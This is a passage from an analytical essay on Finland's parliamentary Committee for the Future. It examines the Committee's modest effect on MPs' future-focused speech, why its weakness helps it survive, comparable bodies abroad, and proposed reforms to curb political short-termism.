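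One sentence in 300 is 0.33 percentage points. As an illustration, suppose that 13 per cent of an MP's sentences are about the future. That is the share in the British House of Commons since the 1940s, according to The House's *The Professor Will See You Now*, though the Finnish share may be different. The MP would then say 39 future-focused sentences in every 300 before joining the Committee and 40 while serving on it. If a typical speech had 30 sentences, the difference would be one more sentence every ten speeches.

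Other influences on temporal focus are much larger than the Committee's. Government ministers in the Australian Senate score about four percentage points higher than other senators, and the gap between the oldest and youngest politicians in four English-speaking parliaments is about five points at most. Longer terms, a proposed cure for short-termism, seem to have less effect than the Committee, though the comparison across countries is rough. Leslie and Hanretty found that giving Australian senators six-year terms instead of three-year ones changed their future focus by -0.04 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -0.18 to 0.09.

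Comparing MPs with themselves before and after they join the committee deals with the simplest kind of selection. If Katainen always talked about the future more than his colleagues did, that difference is present in both periods and cancels out. Comparing members with non-members can also help separate the effect of service from changes that affect everyone, such as a recession that dominates debate. In *Parenthood and legislators' temporal focus*, Hanretty and Childs use this logic to compare House of Commons MPs before and after the birth of a first child with MPs who had no children during their time in the House.

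The comparison does not rule out that the MP changed in some other way at about the time of joining. An MP who becomes worried about climate change after an election might both ask for a seat on the Committee and start talking more about the future. In any before-and-after comparison, ageing could also hide part of a lasting effect, because future focus falls slowly between the ages of 50 and 65 and faster after that, according to *Legislators talk less about the future as they age* (2025). Promotion could be mistaken for a lasting effect, since a former member who becomes a minister will probably talk more about the future because of the new job.

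It also matters which debates the extra sentences come from. According to the secretariat's memo, the plenary takes up the Committee's business six times a term, and members have an obvious reason to speak on those occasions. If most of the extra sentences came from those debates, members would be doing their job for the Committee without bringing a longer view to debates on pensions or roads. A rise in ordinary debates that lasted after members left the Committee would be better evidence of learning. The figure of one in 300 does not distinguish between these possibilities.

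### From talk to decisions

Hanretty and Koskimaa conclude that an institution like the Committee can lead legislators to think more about the future. That is a fair reading if speech reflects thought, but it does not establish that the Committee affects decisions. Leslie and Hanretty call talk about the future "a low hurdle", because it shows what politicians say they care about, not what they would give something up for. An MP risks almost nothing by mentioning the climate of 2050 in a speech, but could lose their seat by voting for a fuel tax whose benefits would come in 2050.

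Research on politicians suggests that knowing more about the future may not be enough to change their choices. *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (2024) followed politicians over three years and studied how they handled trade-offs between the short and long term. Their choices depended strongly on whether they believed voters focus on the short or long term, and they also responded to changes in the short-run cost of a long-term investment. The study found no evidence that being close to an election made a difference. The Committee teaches MPs about technology, demography and climate, but a member can learn all of this and still believe voters will punish anyone who acts on it.

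A study of votes could get closer to decisions than a study of speeches, but Finnish MPs mostly vote with their party, so researchers could learn little from their votes about what any one member had learned. A member who does change a decision probably does so earlier, in a party group or in coalition talks, which have no public transcripts.

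## Limited power, survival and dependence on individuals

The Eduskunta could abolish the Committee simply by changing its own rules of procedure, but Koskimaa and Raunio found no desire to do so. They think the Committee is safe largely because it is weak. Other committees, party leaders and ministers have little reason to oppose a body that takes nothing away from them, but they would have good reason to if it could delay bills. *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures* argues more generally that a future committee cannot both have real legislative influence and last.

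### Contested subjects and safe ones

The Committee faces a smaller version of this trade-off whenever it picks a subject. Immigration or climate change would bring media attention, but members would probably split into government and opposition, as they do in ordinary committees. Less contentious subjects let members deliberate across party lines, but few people outside the Committee may notice.

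The Committee's first report, in 1994, took no firm position on building new nuclear power plants, although two of the six dissenting statements were about that question. Arter recounts that Tuulikki Ukkola, the only Liberal in the Eduskunta, objected that such a report should not aim for a bland consensus.

Contested subjects can also cause friction with other committees. *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future* (Tiihonen 2011) describes several cases. Paula Tiihonen, who had been the Committee's secretary since it began, compiled the review with its two permanent experts. In 1996 there was a dispute over whether the Committee, the Foreign Affairs Committee or the Grand Committee should handle a government report on Europe. In 2009 the Environment and Commerce committees felt that work on the government's climate report had blurred the boundaries between committees. The Committee's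 studies of health care and Russia also entered other committees' territory. Tiihonen says no real problems followed, because the Committee looked further ahead and used different methods.

An official of the Committee had some reason to play down these quarrels, and critics in the 1999 debate accused it of monopolising the future. But the Committee's work on climate and health care came later, and neither seems to have threatened its existence. It can apparently take on contested subjects as long as it sticks to the long term and its reports are not binding.

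### How secure the Committee is

Koskimaa and Raunio divide institutionalisation into an internal and an external side. Internally, members have to accept the committee's ways of working, which should not depend on its founders. Externally, people outside the committee have to regard it as legitimate and expect it to matter in the long run.

Koskimaa and Raunio conclude that the Committee has achieved both. It has kept the same main tasks and the same open, slow, non-partisan style since the 1990s, and defends that style when anyone challenges it. Younger MPs and officials, who find the Committee less odd, are replacing older ones. Its reputation abroad reflects well on the Eduskunta, and few politicians would say in public that the future is unimportant. But Koskimaa and Raunio add that one can also see the Committee as a "harmless sideshow" that lasts partly because it threatens nobody.

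The evidence that the Committee is stable is stronger than the evidence that people value it. Koskimaa and Raunio report that even its critics have got used to it, which is closer to tolerance than to approval. Their assessment of how the Committee works internally relies partly on Tiihonen's own assessment. Nobody seems to have seriously tried to abolish the Committee after 2000, so its ability to survive such an attempt is unproven.

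The Committee's lack of power protects it but may also endanger it. In 1999, lawyers opposed making it permanent because it handled no legislation. Tiihonen thought that MPs' declining interest had become a serious threat. Ambitious MPs may feel that they cannot gain influence there, find the work dull or poor in quality, or get no good publicity from it.

The MP Oras Tynkkynen, the Committee's vice-chair in 2014, raised similar worries in *Resources are scant, but with the right tools we can tackle short-termism* (2014). Tynkkynen named impact as the biggest challenge and asked whether the Committee was adding anything or duplicating other work. Tynkkynen wrote that some MPs considered it "second tier", that most Finns did not know what it did, and that even some of the Committee's own politicians thought four years was a long time. These admissions are believable because Tynkkynen also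 praised the Committee in the article and recommended that others learn from it.

The Committee was also short of money. In 2011 it had €73,000 for research, printing and translation, plus €5,000 a month for a special expert. Funding from Sitra had ended, and there was no money left to translate reports into English. The research budget was much the same in 2020, so inflation had reduced its real value.

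### The comparison with other parliaments

To test their argument beyond Finland, Koskimaa and Raunio emailed a survey to all 192 national legislatures in spring 2020. Only 16 per cent replied, so they also searched every parliament's website. They found ten surviving bodies: committees in Finland, Chile, Brazil, Austria, Iceland, the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay, and research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea. They then interviewed ten officials and MPs who knew these bodies well. Most of the bodies, like the Finnish Committee, work largely outside the ordinary legislative process.

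They also describe three bodies that ended. Israel's parliament appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations, Shlomo Shoham, in 2001. He could attend committee meetings, recommend laws and delay those that neglected future generations. Senior MPs disputed these powers, and nobody replaced him when his five-year term ended. Hungary created a similar ombudsman in 2008, with powers to investigate and potentially to delay policy. In 2012 the post became a much weaker one inside a general human rights office. The Argentine Senate set up a consultative Future Commission in mid-2019. It began a study of the future of work, but the government changed that December and the commission ended without publishing a report.

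Israel and Hungary fit the argument, but power is not the only possible explanation. Both countries gave the job to one person, and Koskimaa and Raunio accept that a single commissioner is bound to divide opinion in a parliament. Both posts also lost political support for other reasons. Tommy Lapid, the Israeli post's main sponsor, retired from politics in 2006, and Fidesz won a landslide in Hungary in 2010. With only two cases, researchers cannot separate the effect of strong powers from that of having a single commissioner or losing political allies.

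Argentina's commission was weak and lasted only a few months. Koskimaa and Raunio explain that it lacked support among senators and had no firm place in the dealings between government and parliament. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that a lack of power alone does not protect a body. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment is a similar case. Its job was to inform legislators about new technology, but a new majority closed it in the mid-1990s to save money and because it seemed politicised.

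The search method may also make weak bodies look more durable than they are, because it is easier to find a committee that still meets on a parliament's website than one that lapsed years ago. Koskimaa and Raunio came across a similar commission in Mexico that was set up in 2004 and later discontinued, but they could not find enough information to include it. Half of the ten surviving bodies were also no more than about four years old at the time of the interviews, which is about as long as Hungary's ombudsman lasted.

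Koskimaa and Raunio make the claim more carefully, calling the Israeli and Hungarian offices "too strong" relative to their support. This is sensible, but they could not measure how much support each office had. If the only sign of weak support is that an office closed, the claim cannot be proved wrong.

There is better evidence that established committees resist potential rivals. The German Bundestag twice considered and rejected a full committee for the future because existing committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them.

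Some newer committees are more involved in legislation than Finland's. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Proactive parliaments*, Lithuania's committee can review and propose legislation, and ministries must report what they do about its recommendations. Paraguay's, founded in late 2023, received 28 bills and government policies in its 2023–2024 session and gave opinions on nine of them. Chile's helped to pass the 2018 law that created a science ministry, and was later reviewing a bill for a national foresight agency.

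None of these committees appears able to block a law, and Paraguay's is too new to provide much evidence about survival. Chile's is the hardest to reconcile with a strict trade-off between power and survival, since it dates from 2012 and has influenced at least one important law. A body that can delay laws without broad support is probably in danger, but a modest role in legislation would not necessarily endanger the Finnish Committee.

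### Chairs and secretaries

A body that has become an institution should not depend much on particular people, but the Committee clearly did in its early years. Its founders, Paloheimo and Tiuri, were its first two chairs, and they disagreed about its direction. Paloheimo stressed the environment and Tiuri stressed technology.

In September 1995 Tiuri proposed that the Eduskunta begin assessing technology, and the following February the Eduskunta made this one of the Committee's formal duties. Tiuri then became chair after beating Sirpa Pietikäinen, a former environment minister, in a ballot for their party's nomination. The Committee might have developed quite differently if Pietikäinen had won.

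Arter reports that some members found Tiuri's style as chair too technical and that at least one frustrated Social Democrat did not seek another term on the Committee after the 1999 election. One departure is weak evidence, but members who can get more influence elsewhere may well leave if they dislike how the chair runs meetings.

The secretariat may matter even more than the chair, because it has only four people and they can stay longer than a chair does. Tiihonen served under the first four chairs, so some habits that seem to be the committee's may have been those of one official.

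Koskimaa and Raunio's figures imply that the Committee gave other committees an average of about four statements a year in 2010–2015. This rose to seven a year in 2016–2018, under a new general secretary. Tiihonen had warned in 2011 that the Committee would lose all its prestige if it became a "submission machine" for others, so we would expect a rise under a different secretary if the secretary's views mattered. But the Committee was also going through an administrative reform, and it gained new duties on sustainable development in 2017. Three years of small numbers are too little evidence to tell which of these mattered most.

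The Committee has, however, outlasted its founders. Paloheimo left parliament in 1995 and Tiuri's time as chair ended in 2003. Under later chairs, the Committee continued to reply to the government, run its own projects and hear academics at length. The government's duty to report on the future also gives the Committee work whoever leads it. Individuals therefore seem to affect its priorities and energy more than its basic tasks. This judgement is based on a few episodes, as nobody has systematically compared the Committee's work under different chairs or secretaries.

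Tiihonen herself wrote that the Committee has to earn respect again in every parliamentary term. She recommended training new members in futures research at the start of each term and making one MP responsible for each project. Both changes would make the Committee less dependent on its staff, though the second would make each project more dependent on one politician.

### Remedies and their costs

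Government Executive's *How Future Thinkers Can Revolutionize Strategic Planning* (2014) reports Jonathan Boston's view that the Finnish model does more to create a supply of foresight than a demand for it. According to Koskimaa and Raunio's summary of his later work, Boston still sees some value in the supply, because regular reports at least prevent policymakers from keeping long-term issues off the agenda altogether. If he is right, reforms that produce more reports would help less than reforms that give ministers and MPs a reason to use them.

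In *Political Institutions for the Future*, the political theorist Simon Caney makes the most ambitious proposal. He would send all policies through a Committee for the Future, which could call ministers and the prime minister to give evidence. Each new government would publish a manifesto for the future and defend it in parliament on a regular "Visions for the Future" day. An independent council of experts, chosen by professional associations, would report on long-term trends and the likely effects of policies. Departments would have to judge their own performance over longer periods.

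Caney expects this to work because politicians do not want to look unprepared when they have to justify themselves in public. That is reasonable up to a point, but Caney also lists dependence on elections as a cause of short-termism, and it is missing from the chart that matches causes with remedies.

Caney also sees no reason why the package would be easier to abolish than other reforms, but gives little argument for this. A committee with a say on every bill would intrude on every other committee, and Koskimaa and Raunio expect such intrusion to provoke resistance. They add that such a role would make the Finnish Committee more like an ordinary one, which it has deliberately avoided. A staff of four could not examine every bill in any depth. Because committee seats follow the parties' strength in the chamber, a majority government would usually have a majority on the committee reviewing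 its bills.

Tiihonen considered a narrower version, in which the Committee would handle only a few bills with very long-term effects, mainly on science and technology. Her examples included a new law on universities, rules on genetically modified plants, and licences for nuclear power stations, which shape energy policy for up to 50 years. This might attract ambitious MPs, and scenario methods suit such decisions. She worried that it would blur the Committee's purpose, and she pointed out that MPs can change little in a bill that a majority government has already agreed. A 2010 survey in the Eduskunta also found no interest in changing the committee structure. Even so, the narrower version seems more workable than reviewing everything. The main drawback is that the Committee would have to argue over each bill with the committee that would normally get it.

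Some proposals call for something closer to the Israeli and Hungarian offices. In a 2006 report, the futures researcher Mika Mannermaa suggested a body that could speak for future generations and, if necessary, go to court on their behalf. Tiihonen liked Mannermaa's proposals as a group but said they needed a larger organisation and more money.

Another option is to attach an assessment of long-term effects to every government bill. Tynkkynen, in *Souvenirs from Oxford, part 2*, lists mandatory assessments among the possible remedies for short-termism. They would not require a special committee, and MPs would receive them before making a decision. Koskimaa and Raunio warn that ministers and MPs might pay more attention to the short-term effects. If the ministry that wants the bill also writes the assessment, it will have an incentive to make the long-term effects look good. An independent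 council like Caney's could check the assessments, at extra cost.

Each ordinary committee could instead choose a few subjects every year and study their long-term consequences. This would answer the old objection that the future is every committee's business, and it would avoid disputes over jurisdiction. But these committees have little time, and Koskimaa and Raunio doubt that members would be motivated to do the extra work.

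They also suggest a "future week", with public debates broadcast live, or question times on single long-term issues. This would be cheap and would take nothing from other committees. The audience might encourage MPs to take part seriously, but speaking in a televised debate would not commit anyone to a policy.

At the end of some terms, the Committee listed ten "pain points" for the parties negotiating the next government, based on its own projects, the ministries' reviews and other committees' comments. This practice needs no new powers, and Tiihonen recommended continuing it, but gives no evidence of whether the lists changed any government programme, which a researcher could check fairly easily.

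Interest in copying the Finnish model continues. King's College London's *The case for reform is stronger than ever* reports that the House of Commons Liaison Committee called for a British Committee for the Future in 2024. *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy* (Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Tully, 2026) calls such a committee an important step forward. But Koskimaa and Raunio advise that not every parliament needs to follow Finland, given that its Committee was hard to build and has so far had little effect on policy.

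Finnish MPs are still discussing the gap between foresight and decisions. Demos Helsinki (2026) reports on a December 2025 panel of four MPs from different parties. One panellist called Finland a model country in foresight in many respects, but said the real challenge was how much of it reached legislation and everyday policy. Another comment from the event was that long-term cooperation between parties is uncomfortable because each has to give up some of its own priorities.
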